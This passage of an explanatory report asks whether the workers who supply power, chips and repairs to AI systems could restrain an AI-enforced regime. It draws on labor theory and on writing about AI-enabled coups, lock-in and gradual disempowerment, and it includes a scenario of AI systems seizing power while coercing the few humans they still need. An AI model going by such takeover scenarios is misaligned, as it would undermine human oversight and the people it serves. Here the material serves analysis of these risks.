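# Whether the workers who run chip fabs, data centers and power plants keep leverage over an AI-enforced regime

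## Who keeps AI hardware running

Artificial intelligence depends on people to extract fuel, operate power stations, make chips and repair servers. These workers might be able to restrain a government that ruled through AI if they stopped work or did it badly. Their leverage would depend on how much the government still needed them, and for how long.

An AI-enforced regime is a government or ruling group that relies mainly on AI systems, instead of human officials, police and soldiers, to monitor people and enforce its rules. No such regime exists. Governments already use AI to watch their citizens, but people still make the arrests and run the prisons, and any of them can refuse an order. A regime that had automated those jobs would no longer have to fear a mutiny in the police or the army, but it would still need electricity, working servers and, in time, new chips. The workers who supply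 these things have leverage if they can win a concession by threatening to stop or degrade their work.

### From fuel to computation

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces the supply chain behind OpenAI's ChatGPT from mines to data centers. It finds that a few companies, or in some places just one, dominate parts of the chain, and it treats those bottlenecks as openings for regulation and resistance. Workers along the chain do very different jobs, and some links employ far fewer people than others.

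The first group of workers supplies fuel to power plants. Gas supply requires technicians to check wellheads and pressure readings, mechanics to service pipeline compressors, and controllers to monitor the flow and operate valves remotely. Coal supply requires miners and train crews every day. Nuclear plants also depend on fuel workers, but they refuel only every year or two, so a stoppage would take longer to affect them. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, but they do need technicians.

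At a power station, control-room operators start and stop the generating units and adjust their output, while colleagues walk the plant looking for leaks, overheating and unusual vibration. Electricians and mechanics handle daily repairs. For major overhauls, the station shuts down a unit and brings in outside crews, who open the turbine and replace worn parts.

Grid dispatchers keep electricity supply equal to demand, with automatic controls making the finest adjustments. They also decide which lines can go out of service for repair. Line crews and substation technicians fix storm damage, replace transformers and cut back trees.

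Some of the largest AI sites now rely less on the power grid. The research group Epoch AI reports that the campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate program, uses both on-site natural gas and grid power. A two-gigawatt campus under construction in neighboring Shackelford County is to run on its own gas microgrid, a small power network that serves one site. A campus like that depends much less on grid dispatchers and line crews. It still needs pipeline workers, and it has to employ its own turbine operators, so more of the essential jobs are at one site.

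Inside the data center, technicians replace failed servers, drives and cables. Facilities engineers maintain the electrical and cooling equipment, guards control access, and logistics staff receive and store spare parts. The work goes on day and night, and much of it requires someone in the building. When Oracle was recruiting for Abilene, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics counted at least 35 openings for technicians and several more for night technicians. All of these technicians had to live within 50 miles. Cooling also makes the site depend on the local waterworks, since a very large data center can use 11 to 19 million liters of water a day, according to figures that Muldoon and colleagues cite.

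Published headcounts for data centers vary by more than a factor of ten, partly because they count different things. The lowest figure for Abilene, 57 jobs, is the minimum number of permanent full-time positions that the developer Lancium promised in exchange for a limit on its taxable property value, according to the business news site Quartz. The local development corporation expects about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase, and Crusoe, another of the developers, plans to hire more than 100 people. Microsoft employed only 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a 2024 company document reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025), and expected to employ 791 by the end of 2026, contractors included.

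In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Oracle's Josh Pitcock (2026) gives a much higher figure, typically more than a thousand people per site once operations begin and grow. Pitcock wrote to persuade communities that data centers bring work, and Oracle has yet to fill most of the nearly 8,000 operating jobs it promises across four states. Still, a finished campus with several buildings, guards and warehouse staff could easily employ many times the minimum in a tax agreement. A range of a hundred to a little over a thousand people per large site seems fair. Even the top of that range is a small workforce for a campus like Abilene's, which has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

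Permanent staff are only part of the workforce. Developers build the biggest campuses in phases over decades and refit older buildings for newer chips, which creates repeated waves of short-term jobs (Goldman and Rapp, 2026, *Inside today's AI data centers*). More than 8,000 construction workers have worked at Abilene. If builders walked out, expansion would stop but installed servers would keep running. Technology companies also rely on temporary and contract workers inside operating data centers, and Muldoon and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which those workers have weaker rights than direct employees. Contractors are also easier to dismiss and have less reason to be loyal.

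Servers wear out and newer ones outperform them, so data centers depend on chip factories, or fabs. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, describes the manufacturing process in its 2025 *Strategic report*. A fab deposits a thin film of material on a silicon wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer, and projects a circuit pattern onto it with light, a step called lithography. It then bakes and develops the wafer, etches away unwanted material, sometimes implants ions to tune the electrical properties, and strips off the remaining coating. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer of the chip, through hundreds of controlled steps, and a finished chip can take up to six months.

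Automated systems do much of the routine handling in a modern fab, and the people there mostly deal with processes that drift and equipment that breaks. Process engineers study wafer measurements and correct the settings, equipment technicians clean and repair the tools, and facilities crews maintain the supply of purified water, gases and filtered air. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of AI chips, employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. That figure covers the whole company, including people who make chips for phones and cars, so fewer workers are essential to AI chips.

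TSMC in turn depends on toolmakers, above all on ASML, the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest features on a chip using light of a very short wavelength, which they produce by firing lasers at droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Around 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support, including the field engineers who install and repair the machines at customers' sites. They look after thousands of systems that chipmakers want to run continuously.

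ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day for Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona. In the morning Alameda reads the night team's report, decides with the engineers on the fab floor which faults come first, and prepares to brief the customer. When a machine is down, the engineers on site work on it while Alameda studies its data remotely and plans the repair. Alameda also schedules maintenance and watches for early signs of failure. Local staff resolve about 95 percent of problems and pass the rest to a regional support network. AI already helps to predict and diagnose faults, but ASML says that newer and more complex systems such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise."

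The toolmakers depend on suppliers of parts and materials. About 900 companies provide the parts and modules in ASML's products, and suppliers account for roughly 80 percent of its bill of materials. One of them, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, helps to develop the optics. Fabs themselves buy silicon wafers, specialty gases and light-sensitive chemicals from firms whose staff purify, test and ship them. Mines and smelters are further up the supply chain. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, obtained tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies, Muldoon and colleagues note. With so many sources, a stoppage at one smelter would matter little, but a stoppage at the only maker of a specialized part would matter more.

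### Four ways to withhold work

Workers anywhere on this chain can withhold their labor in four ways. One is an open strike, in which they stop work together and publicly state their demands. The disruption to the other side is easy to see, and the strikers' names are usually known.

In a slowdown, people keep working but produce less. One version is work-to-rule, in which they follow every regulation exactly. Power stations and fabs have detailed safety and quality procedures, and normal output often depends on workers using judgment about how to apply them. A technician who completes every check in full has broken no rule, so it is hard for management to punish the tactic without admitting that it expected shortcuts.

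Covert sabotage means secretly damaging equipment or spoiling output. Workers who do it are safe only as long as the cause stays hidden, but a ruler who takes a breakdown for an accident has no reason to concede anything. Sabotage can therefore weaken a regime without giving anyone leverage over it. To gain leverage, workers need the regime to suspect that the damage is deliberate and to believe that a concession would end it.

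Withholding expertise is even less conspicuous. People who know how to do something feign ignorance, refuse to train a successor, resign or leave the country. What they withhold is often tacit knowledge, which practitioners have never written down. ASML has been losing such knowledge through retirement, without anyone refusing to share it. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 lithography machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use, but the engineers who know them well have been retiring. About ten years ago the company began a program to keep the machines running until at least 2035, and its engineers have had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer components. Losing a few specialists can therefore cause problems even for the firm that designed the equipment, though it could recover much of their knowledge if it had years, money and working machines to study.

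### Scarcity and position

Whether these tactics would hurt depends on who uses them. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguishes associational power, which workers gain by forming unions, parties and other organizations, from structural power, which results "simply from the location of workers within the economic system." In *Forces of Labor*, a history of labor unrest since 1870, Beverly Silver (2003) builds on Wright's distinction and names two sources of structural power.

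Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, whether because their skills are scarce, because unemployment is low, or because they can leave the labor market and live on something other than wages. They have workplace bargaining power when they hold a key position in tightly connected production, where a few people can stop far more than their own work. A stoppage in one section of an assembly line halts the whole line, and a railway strike can halt companies that keep no stock of parts.

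Workers can lose marketplace power while gaining the power to stop production. In Silver's account, the assembly line reduced workers' marketplace power because employers could fill jobs with people who had little industrial experience, but it also allowed a small number of well-placed activists to shut a plant. Early observers saw only the loss of skill and expected mass production to destroy the labor movement, and they changed their minds after the unions had won.

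Data center technicians are in a somewhat similar position. They work directly on running servers, but Oracle recruits people with no experience in the industry and supports a 12-week course that prepares veterans for the job, so a regime could probably find substitutes within months. Microsoft has also spread the chips that serve ChatGPT over several regions, so no single building is a bottleneck. Muldoon and colleagues describe this arrangement as vital for keeping the service going through wars and natural disasters. Technicians would have to act at many sites at once to use their position.

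Few people can do the work of EUV field engineers, and nearly every advanced AI chip passes through the machines they maintain. If they refused to work, they would cut the supply of future chips, but existing chips would keep running. Power station operators come closer to being both hard to replace and able to cause immediate disruption, at least where a data center has no other source of electricity. Parts of the supply chain also differ enormously in how long they can run unattended. This matters as much as how scarce the workers are or how much depends on their work in determining who could force a regime to bargain.

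Wright and Silver developed these ideas to explain conflicts between workers and employers, and some apply to an AI-enforced regime better than others. An employer usually wants profit and will pay to restart production. A regime might accept heavy economic losses as long as the computers it uses for enforcement stayed on. It could also control food, housing or bank accounts so that workers couldn't live without wages. Associational power looks the most vulnerable, because unions have historically depended on laws that protect the right to organize, and a regime can repeal those laws. Structural power needs no legal permission, but workers still have to trust one another enough to use it. Silver also raises the possibility that how much power workers have does not strictly correspond to how they use it.

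## The case that these workers remain a check

The idea that workers could restrain an AI-enforced regime comes from the much older idea that rulers cannot govern alone, so the people who do their work can bring them down by stopping.

### Rulers and their helpers

Around 1548, while still a teenager, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man could dominate a million. He answered that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs the people's own eyes to spy on them and their own hands to beat them. The people can therefore bring him down without attacking him, by withdrawing their support: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

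La Boétie also saw that a tyrant depends on some people more than others. Five or six have his ear, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and finances. Below them, many more people benefit. La Boétie thought this chain protected the tyrant better than any palace guard. If he was right, a ruler could fall without the whole country rising up, as long as enough people in the chain withdrew their support.

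The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed the idea into a theory of nonviolent resistance. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, meaning people's belief that the ruler has a right to command; the number of people who obey and help; their skills and knowledge; habits and beliefs that favor obedience; material resources, such as property and transport; and sanctions, the punishments a ruler can inflict. All six depend on cooperation, even sanctions, because police and soldiers have to be willing to carry them out.

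In Sharp's theory, disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions take part and how much the rulers depend on them. A regime that automated its police would need far fewer people, but it might depend on some of them completely. A few hundred indispensable engineers might then have more power over it than a million citizens it could ignore. Sharp also thought that refusal has to continue under punishment to succeed, and that it has to be organized, because a united ruling group can deal with isolated individuals one by one.

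Martin's sympathetic critique, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), objected that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out much of what keeps people obedient. Workers can in principle walk off the job, but differences in pay, status, gender and ethnicity divide them, and a regime may have won some of them over with favors. Martin also argued that technology affects who can withdraw support. For example, a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to resist. La Boétie and Sharp explain why rulers depend on people in general, but judging whether a particular group could stop a particular regime requires looking at the equipment the regime runs on and who operates it.

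### What coal did for workers

In *Carbon Democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2011) argues that people had always had grievances and demands, but coal gave those demands a "technical force" that the powerful could not easily ignore. Before coal, most energy came from crops, wood, animals, wind and water, and much of the population helped to produce it in small amounts. In a coal economy, far fewer people produced and moved the energy, and they handled it in huge quantities. It traveled from the mine to railways, ports and factories along narrow routes, and the workers at the main junctions could slow it down or cut it off.

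American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries between 1881 and 1905, and their strikes lasted much longer. Mitchell attributes this militancy partly to their habit of working in pairs underground with little supervision. But the figures don't show that the strikes succeeded. Miners at Zonguldak, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, and coal heavers at Port Said in Egypt also went on strike and were as bold as the miners of northern Europe, but they were in a weaker position. Their coal did not supply large industries at home, so they could not paralyze the country.

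In an earlier article, *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) credits the threat from miners, railway workers and dockers with helping to push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programs and universal suffrage. The threat seems to have been only part of the cause, because the First World War also weakened governments across Europe in the same period. Still, helping to win the vote is a far larger achievement than winning a pay rise.

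Coal workers later lost much of this power. Oil requires fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations do the work of railway crews, and shippers can reroute a tanker to avoid a strike. After the Second World War, American planners promoted Western Europe's switch from coal to oil, partly to undermine the miners. Mitchell compares coal's routes to a tree, where everything passes through one trunk, and oil's to an electrical grid, where the flow can go around a blockage.

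The AI supply chain has parts like the grid and parts like the tree. Microsoft spreads its chips across several regions, which makes its computing more like the grid. A campus with a single on-site gas plant is more like the tree, and so is the production of advanced chips, nearly all of which depend on one company's lithography machines.

### From soldiers to technicians

An AI-enforced regime would shorten La Boétie's chain of people who keep a tyrant in power. Cameras and software would watch the population, drones and robots would use force on it, and the ruler could dismiss most of the six thousand. The regime would then depend on the people who tend the machines instead of on soldiers and officials.

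In some ways these workers would be better placed than the soldiers were, because there are fewer of them and so fewer have to agree to act. A thousand people may be the entire staff of a large data center campus, while an army can usually survive the desertion of a thousand soldiers.

Their refusal to work could also weaken the force that would punish them for it. Soldiers sent against striking miners could still march and shoot without coal, but drones and surveillance software need electricity, so a power strike could disable the tools the regime would use to break it up. The regime would presumably save its remaining electricity for enforcement rather than homes and shops, so the strike would have this effect only if it reached the plants that supply the regime's own computers.

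Skilled work is also hard to extract by force. Sharp argued that rulers need more than grudging, outward compliance from their helpers. A guard can make an engineer stand in front of a broken machine but can't easily tell whether the engineer is trying to fix it, especially if the repair depends on tacit knowledge. Sharp also held that rulers need more assistance as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. For an AI-enforced regime, much of that assistance would be computation. Watching everyone all the time would take more chips and electricity than watching a few suspects, and would make the regime more vulnerable to the people who supply that hardware and power.

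Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also take the power to withhold labor seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect AI to turn capital into labor, so that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They worry about citizens whose work is no longer needed, and argue that government payments would not be enough because a later government could stop them. They suggest that states could also give each person a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. This would provide leverage "akin to how laborers currently have the power to withhold their work."

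The proposal supports the view that withholding labor limits concentrated power, since it aims to preserve a similar check. It also implies that the workers' own leverage will fade. A key may be a weaker protection than a job that only a few people can do. It gives its holder control over computing power only as long as the hardware requires it, and a regime that owned the hardware might be able to bypass it.

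Hendrycks and colleagues think the distribution of economic gains will depend on bottlenecks. If strong bottlenecks remain after AI has displaced much of the workforce, people with the remaining scarce abilities may capture most of the gains. If AI is general enough to eliminate the bottlenecks, the gains could go to the owners of computing power instead. Political leverage would probably follow the same pattern, so the case that these workers remain a check is strongest where their skills are scarce and machines are far from replacing them.

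### The makers of turbines and transformers

Electrical equipment is one such bottleneck today. In *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026), an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, labor organizer Ben Carroll of the Southern Workers Assembly argues that the people who make this equipment have leverage over the whole AI industry. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, supply more than 75 percent of the world's gas turbines. Their main American plants, in Greenville, Charlotte and Savannah, together employ about 4,500 people. Factories in much the same region make large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel over the grid.

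Manufacturers generally build these turbines to order, so there is no stock of finished ones to draw on during a strike. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). That is enough for nearly a hundred campuses the size of Abilene's, though data centers are only some of the customers. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) puts the wait for a large turbine at five to seven years.

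A buyer whose turbine is late because of a strike can't easily get one elsewhere. But a three-month strike adds only 5 percent to a five-year wait, and a government can put its own orders first. According to Carroll's Jacobin article, the White House was already considering moving American technology companies ahead of foreign buyers.

The people who install the equipment are scarce too. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that industry leaders increasingly see labor as a binding constraint, as much as chips and power. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said that the company's data center expansion alone will employ 20 percent of the current skilled-trades workforce, according to The Washington Post's *The skilled trade shortage* (2026). This gives electricians and welders a great deal of what Silver calls marketplace bargaining power, but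 not a common purpose. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that construction unions are well placed to make demands about safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. But it also finds blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides of the campaign against data centers, and people who earn a living from the expansion have a reason to want it to continue.

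Carroll is writing about companies in a democracy that are in a hurry to grow, and he is trying to organize the workers he describes. The network he wants in the turbine and transformer plants is only beginning to form. A regime that already had enough computing power to govern could wait out a strike by turbine makers, just as it could one by builders. However, GE Vernova's machines generate about 55 percent of America's electricity, so a refusal to supply parts and repairs would eventually affect existing power stations. Equipment makers would have the most leverage while a future regime was still building its data centers, but they might not know then what they were helping to build.

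### When a strike would succeed

None of these writers gives a rule for when a refusal would work. A simple model devised for this report uses three lengths of time, all counted from the day work stops. Reserve time is how long the regime can keep going on stocks, spares and automation. Replacement time is how long it needs to replace the workers with other people or machines. Holding time is how long the workers can keep refusing before hunger, fear, arrest or division ends the refusal.

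The regime comes under pressure when its reserves run out. The pressure ends when the workers give in or the regime replaces them, whichever happens first:

**Duration of pressure = the smaller of holding time and replacement time, minus reserve time**

A strike fails if it ends before it starts to harm the regime. If it lasts longer, the regime yields only if the harm from that point until the strike ends is greater than what it would lose by conceding.

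Suppose a thousand people run the gas supply and generators for a regime's main computing campus. If they strike, managers and automatic controls can keep the electricity on for two weeks. The regime needs twelve weeks to train replacements, and the strikers can hold out for eight. The strike therefore puts pressure on the regime for six weeks, from the end of the second week to the end of the eighth. If each of those weeks costs the regime $50 million, it will lose $300 million.

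Each striker wants a raise of $10,000 a year. That would cost $10 million a year in total, or $100 million over a decade, so the regime does better to pay. If both sides knew these numbers, the threat of a strike would be enough to win the raise. The table shows what happens to the same demand when one of the three times changes.

| Situation | Reserve time (weeks) | Holding time (weeks) | Replacement time (weeks) | Pressure (weeks) | Regime's loss | Does it grant the raise? |
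|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 8 | 12 | 6 | $300 million | Yes |
| A strike fund doubles holding time | 2 | 16 | 12 | 10 | $500 million | Yes |
| Arrests halve holding time | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 | $100 million | No, the loss only equals the cost |
| Replacements are nearly ready | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | $50 million | No |
| The regime has larger reserves | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 | None | No |

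The strike fund pays for eight more weeks but adds only four weeks of pressure, because the replacements arrive after twelve. In the original example, the regime would gain nothing by cutting its training time from twelve weeks to nine, since the strikers would give up after eight anyway. Workers and rulers both have to know whether the strikers will give up before the replacements arrive.

Suppose the same strikers demand that the rulers give up power, and the rulers would not do so for less than $50 billion. If the strike costs them $50 million a week, it would have to cause losses for a thousand weeks, or about 19 years, to reach that amount. A raise costs the rulers little because they keep the state that pays for it and can recover the money later through taxes. If they surrender power, they lose the state and perhaps their freedom or their lives, and they can't undo it.

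A steady weekly loss may understate what a strike could do, however. If the regime's surveillance failed for six weeks, its opponents might organize and overthrow it. A 20 percent chance of that would raise the rulers' expected loss by $10 billion, enough to justify much larger concessions than a raise, such as freeing prisoners or ending a surveillance program. Resigning would lose them $50 billion, so they would still rather risk being overthrown. They would step down only if the strike made their fall almost certain, or if someone offered them a safe way out.

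How hard rulers resist a concession also depends on how it would affect the next dispute. A right to form independent unions might cost little money, but it would let workers hold out longer, so rulers might resist it almost as hard as a demand that they step down. A raise would strengthen workers less, and the regime could use the quiet that followed to stockpile parts and train replacements.

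## The case that the check is weak or temporary

A regime that built stockpiles and trained substitutes after each strike might eventually stop needing the strikers. Skeptics make four separate arguments against the workers' power. First, machines may come to do all the work. Second, well before then, rulers may depend less on people in general. Third, rulers may be able to buy off or frighten the few workers they still need. Fourth, workers who could stop a regime may not want to.

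### If machines could do every job

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, asks whether an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stay in power for millions of years. It divides past coups and revolutions into two kinds. In one, essential supporters such as the army overthrew the government or let others do so. In the other, rebels won even though those supporters fought them. If loyal AI systems did all the critical work, no human supporters would be left to switch sides, and rebels would have to overpower a far stronger opponent.

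The same reasoning covers power stations and factories. The institution could give AI systems any task it needed to survive, including producing energy and materials. The rest of the population could then do it no serious harm "by inaction," such as a strike. Replacement time would be shorter than reserve time, so a strike would not hurt the institution.

All of this depends on AI being able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which *AGI and Lock-in* assumes rather than shows. The essay covers what would be feasible with such AI, not how likely it is. It also assumes that the institution has no military or economic rival and that its AI systems reliably keep to its goals, a problem the essay considers unsolved but probably solvable. If all three premises hold, it is hard to see how a strike could succeed, but the argument has very little bearing on a country where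 people still repair the turbines.

Two of the essay's points apply earlier. First, an institution could work toward permanent security in stages, making itself safe for a few decades and using that time to prepare for the next few. Second, it could get essential services from several providers that were unlikely to fail together, which would work with human providers too. A regime with ten separately managed power plants could survive a strike at one of them.

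A regime that assigned an AI system to watch each person, an option the essay considers, might still be far from independent of its workers. In 2022 Amazon rented out eight Nvidia A100 chips for about $10 an hour, and the essay estimates that eight such chips match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 50 million would cost $4.4 trillion. The essay predicts that computing will become much cheaper and says far lighter surveillance would probably be enough. But it also says the chips that existed at the time could run only a few million of these watchers. A regime that wanted 50 million would need hundreds of millions of A100s or their equivalent, and people would have to make them until machines could run the fabs.

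### Before full automation

The period before full automation could be short or long. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when the world will have self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median guess is 50 years.

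Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee expects the number to stay high because machines often do 99 percent of a job and leave a person to do the rest. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, that person has to be there. A workforce this large and spread out is hard to replace, but it is also hard to organize, since a miner in Chile and a fab technician in Taiwan may have no contact with each other.

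Lee and Cotra disagree more sharply about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of what those workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

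If Cotra is right, specialists could lose their leverage while robots were still clumsy. She and Lee can both imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. A regime would then still need people for physical work, but almost any healthy adult would do, so it could break a strike by experienced technicians by giving the earpieces to others. Lee doubts that people would accept this, but hungry people might, especially if the regime controlled the food. This seems a more serious threat to the workers than the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, because it requires much less advanced technology.

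A regime could also be secure without self-sufficient AI. In a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems that seized power for themselves could keep control "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks." Human rulers with obedient AI might manage the same. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure how hard the last few workers would be to replace. Rulers might then overestimate their robots and provoke a strike they could not survive, or workers might overestimate their own importance and strike without interrupting the power supply.

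### Rulers who need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from La Boétie's observation that even dictators rely on other people. AI loyal to one person could replace soldiers, civil servants and the rest of the workforce. Strikes "might be rendered ineffective," and the new ruler could replace even the people who helped with the coup.

The claim about strikes holds only if AI outperforms top experts and robots can fully replace manual workers. The coup itself requires less, because a plotter would not have to automate the whole military. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, if they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

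In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a coup can succeed without majority support. Soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If no one contradicts them, even a majority that dislikes the new rulers may go along, because each person thinks the others support the new rulers. Davidson thinks a tenth of a robot army could be enough for a coup if the other nine-tenths were programmed to do nothing in a crisis.

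But Davidson also describes a coup in Ghana in which the officers took power but eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. They needed the rest of society to "play ball." Davidson expects that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those uncooperative people too, though it would then have to do the work of a whole country, which is much more than guarding the rulers.

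A regime can replace soldiers and officials without replacing technicians. Software can process permits and drones can patrol streets while a person still has to go into a substation to fix a transformer. Automating the army may even create technical work. Davidson expects automated forces to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and people would have to maintain it all until robots could.

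The technicians would be in a worse position, though, even if they kept their jobs. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to act against their own people. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Strikers facing drones could not hope for such refusals. Automating the army would not change replacement time but could shorten holding time, and in the example of the thousand gas and generator workers, halving the holding time was enough to lose them their raise.

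Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without a coup. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Companies and governments that keep people in their jobs will fall behind competitors that use AI, so each has a reason to replace a few more workers. Unions lose leverage once employers have an alternative to their members. They add that people who noticed this process might not be able to stop it, because the companies gaining from automation could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

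They compare the result to a rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil rather than taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, makes the same comparison but wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with Venezuela, as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman use oil money to pay for extensive public services and government jobs. Kulveit and colleagues give a more useful account, in which rulers use the revenue to keep the loyalty of groups they still need, such as the army and the social elite.

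An oil state still needs the people who run its wells, so most citizens can lose their influence while a few essential workers keep theirs. An argument about the whole population therefore does not settle what happens to turbine operators or EUV engineers. One part of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that their position could improve for a time. It predicts that companies and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, before AI can do the work. Fewer young people would then train as technicians, so those already trained would be scarcer.

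### Buying and coercing the last workers

Cotra points out that if automation reduces the essential workforce from millions to thousands, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" might be enough to keep an AI takeover going. Cotra is worried about AI systems acting on their own, but a human ruler could use the same methods: choose loyal people, pay them extremely well, house them away from everyone else, and threaten them if they hesitate.

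Buying workers' loyalty costs less the further automation has gone, because there are fewer workers to pay. At $1 million a year each, the thousand people who run a large data center campus would cost $1 billion, and the 4,500 people at the main American turbine plants would cost $4.5 billion. The small numbers that Jacobin describes as a source of power therefore also make these workers cheap to win over. TSMC's 90,000 employees would cost $90 billion, and ten million people would cost $10 trillion. A regime could easily afford to pay its data center staff this much, but not everyone in today's supply chain.

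Workers who are hard to replace can also be highly paid, and Forethought's *Policy ideas* treats the salaries of AI company employees as evidence of their bargaining power. But workers who accept a fortune in return for loyalty have used their leverage for themselves, and they could be rich and powerful without making anyone else freer.

It is harder for a regime to punish workers it depends on. In one scenario Davidson describes to Filan, a president with a robot army fires and jails officials who refuse to go along. That works if software can do their jobs. But a regime that jails the only engineer who can repair a lithography machine can't get the machine repaired. Selecting for loyalty also requires more engineers than jobs. A regime that wants to employ only the most loyal fifth of qualified engineers needs five of them for every job. It could still threaten an engineer's family, or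 jail one of ten engineers to frighten the other nine.

The check is also weaker when a job requires fewer people. Suppose ten qualified engineers decide independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing to work for the regime. The regime then has an 89 percent chance of filling a job that one person can do alone, but a 32 percent chance of filling one that takes three. In practice the engineers would influence one another. A public refusal might encourage others to refuse, and an arrest might deter them.

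A regime could make skilled workers easier to replace by training more of them before it cracked down. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this. CSIS notes that Google announced a $10 million grant in April 2025 to train electricians, and that Microsoft, Amazon and TSMC have formed partnerships with community colleges. The electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. New members would strengthen the union, but each electrician would be easier to replace. Nobody could train EUV engineers on that scale so quickly, so a ruler who depended on them would probably have to motivate them with money for years before it was safe to threaten them.

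### What workers might want

Workers who can shut down a power station may not want to use that power to free anyone. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports that unionized construction workers in the United States have allied with technology companies against local opposition to data centers. Wanting construction jobs doesn't imply wanting a dictatorship, but some of the people with the most leverage over AI's expansion are using their political influence to speed it up. Workers have also used their leverage against democracy. In Northern Ireland in 1974, a strike by Protestant workers brought down an elected power-sharing government.

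The staff of an AI-enforced regime might share its nationalism or religion, or fear what would replace it. If the regime had chosen them for loyalty, many probably would. Others might oppose it privately but keep working because they assumed their colleagues supported it, like the soldiers in Singh's account of coups. The regime's supporters would strike only if they changed their minds, but the silent opponents might act if they knew how many others felt the same.

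Forethought's *Policy ideas* proposes that researchers at AI companies form a coalition, agree on uses of AI they will not accept, and enforce those limits with boycotts, perhaps through individual pledges. Power station operators could make similar pledges before a crisis, so that each would know roughly how many others were prepared to refuse. If the pledges were public, though, they would also give a future regime a list of people to dismiss first.

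Workers with a veto could restrain a regime, but mainly from doing things they themselves objected to. They would be most likely to strike over arrests of colleagues, pay cuts or danger to their families. They might not strike at all over the persecution of a minority to which none of them belonged.

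## How long the hardware would run without its workers

Workers who objected to a regime would have to stay off the job for longer than its reserve time, which is how long the equipment keeps running without them plus how long the regime can then manage without its output. Power stations and fabs can both stop within hours, but a power cut soon threatens the servers, while a regime could go years without new chips.

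### Power stations and the grid

Estimates of how long power stations would run unattended are informal, because no country has tested it. A reader asked The Straight Dope, a column that answers odd questions, how long the electricity would last if zombies overran North America. SDStaff Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power station control rooms, consulted nuclear operators and pipeline experts before replying.

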